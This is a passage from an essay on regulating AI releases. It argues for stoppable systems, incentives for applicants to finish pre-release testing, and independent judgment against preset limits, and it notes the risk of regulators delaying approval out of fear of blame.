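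**Someone must be able to stop the system, and stopping it must end most of the harm.** Requiring that no harm be permanent would rule out almost everything, because a lost vote or a drug's side effect can be permanent for the person concerned. It is more sensible to give permanent harm its full weight and consider who bears it. A seriously ill patient can choose to accept such a risk, while the victim of an attack planned with an AI model cannot. A danger that could be both permanent and widespread therefore needs testing before release, and so does a model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

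**Finishing the test must be worth more to the applicant than leaving it unfinished.** The authority can withhold the system from most users until the test is done, or let the approval expire on a fixed date. Expiry is a less believable threat if people already depend on the system, as HealthCare.gov's customers did when its six-month authorization was about to run out, because enforcing it means switching off a working service. When everyone needs the system at once, as in an election, the authority should keep the old equipment ready. Gans similarly argues that AI regulators can act on bad news more easily if developers have kept alternative designs available.

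**Someone independent of the applicant should judge the result against a limit set in advance.** A model by Henry and colleagues offers some support for this. In it, a company tests more before launch if the regulator commits to withdrawing the product once the evidence against it reaches a set level than if the company faces damages that would lead it to withdraw at the same point. The limit may have to change as AI models do, but the authority should loosen it only before anyone has seen the result, and should explain the change publicly when it does so.

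An authority could also misuse these conditions by treating every doubt as a reason to refuse. In *Judged in Hindsight*, Malladi (2020) finds that a regulator that will be judged afterwards may limit or delay approval even when it is not waiting for new information. People harmed by a defective product can complain about the official who approved it, while those who would have benefited from a delayed product may never know what they missed. An authority that insists on testing first should therefore publish an estimate of the losses the delay will cause and say what it expects to learn in the meantime.
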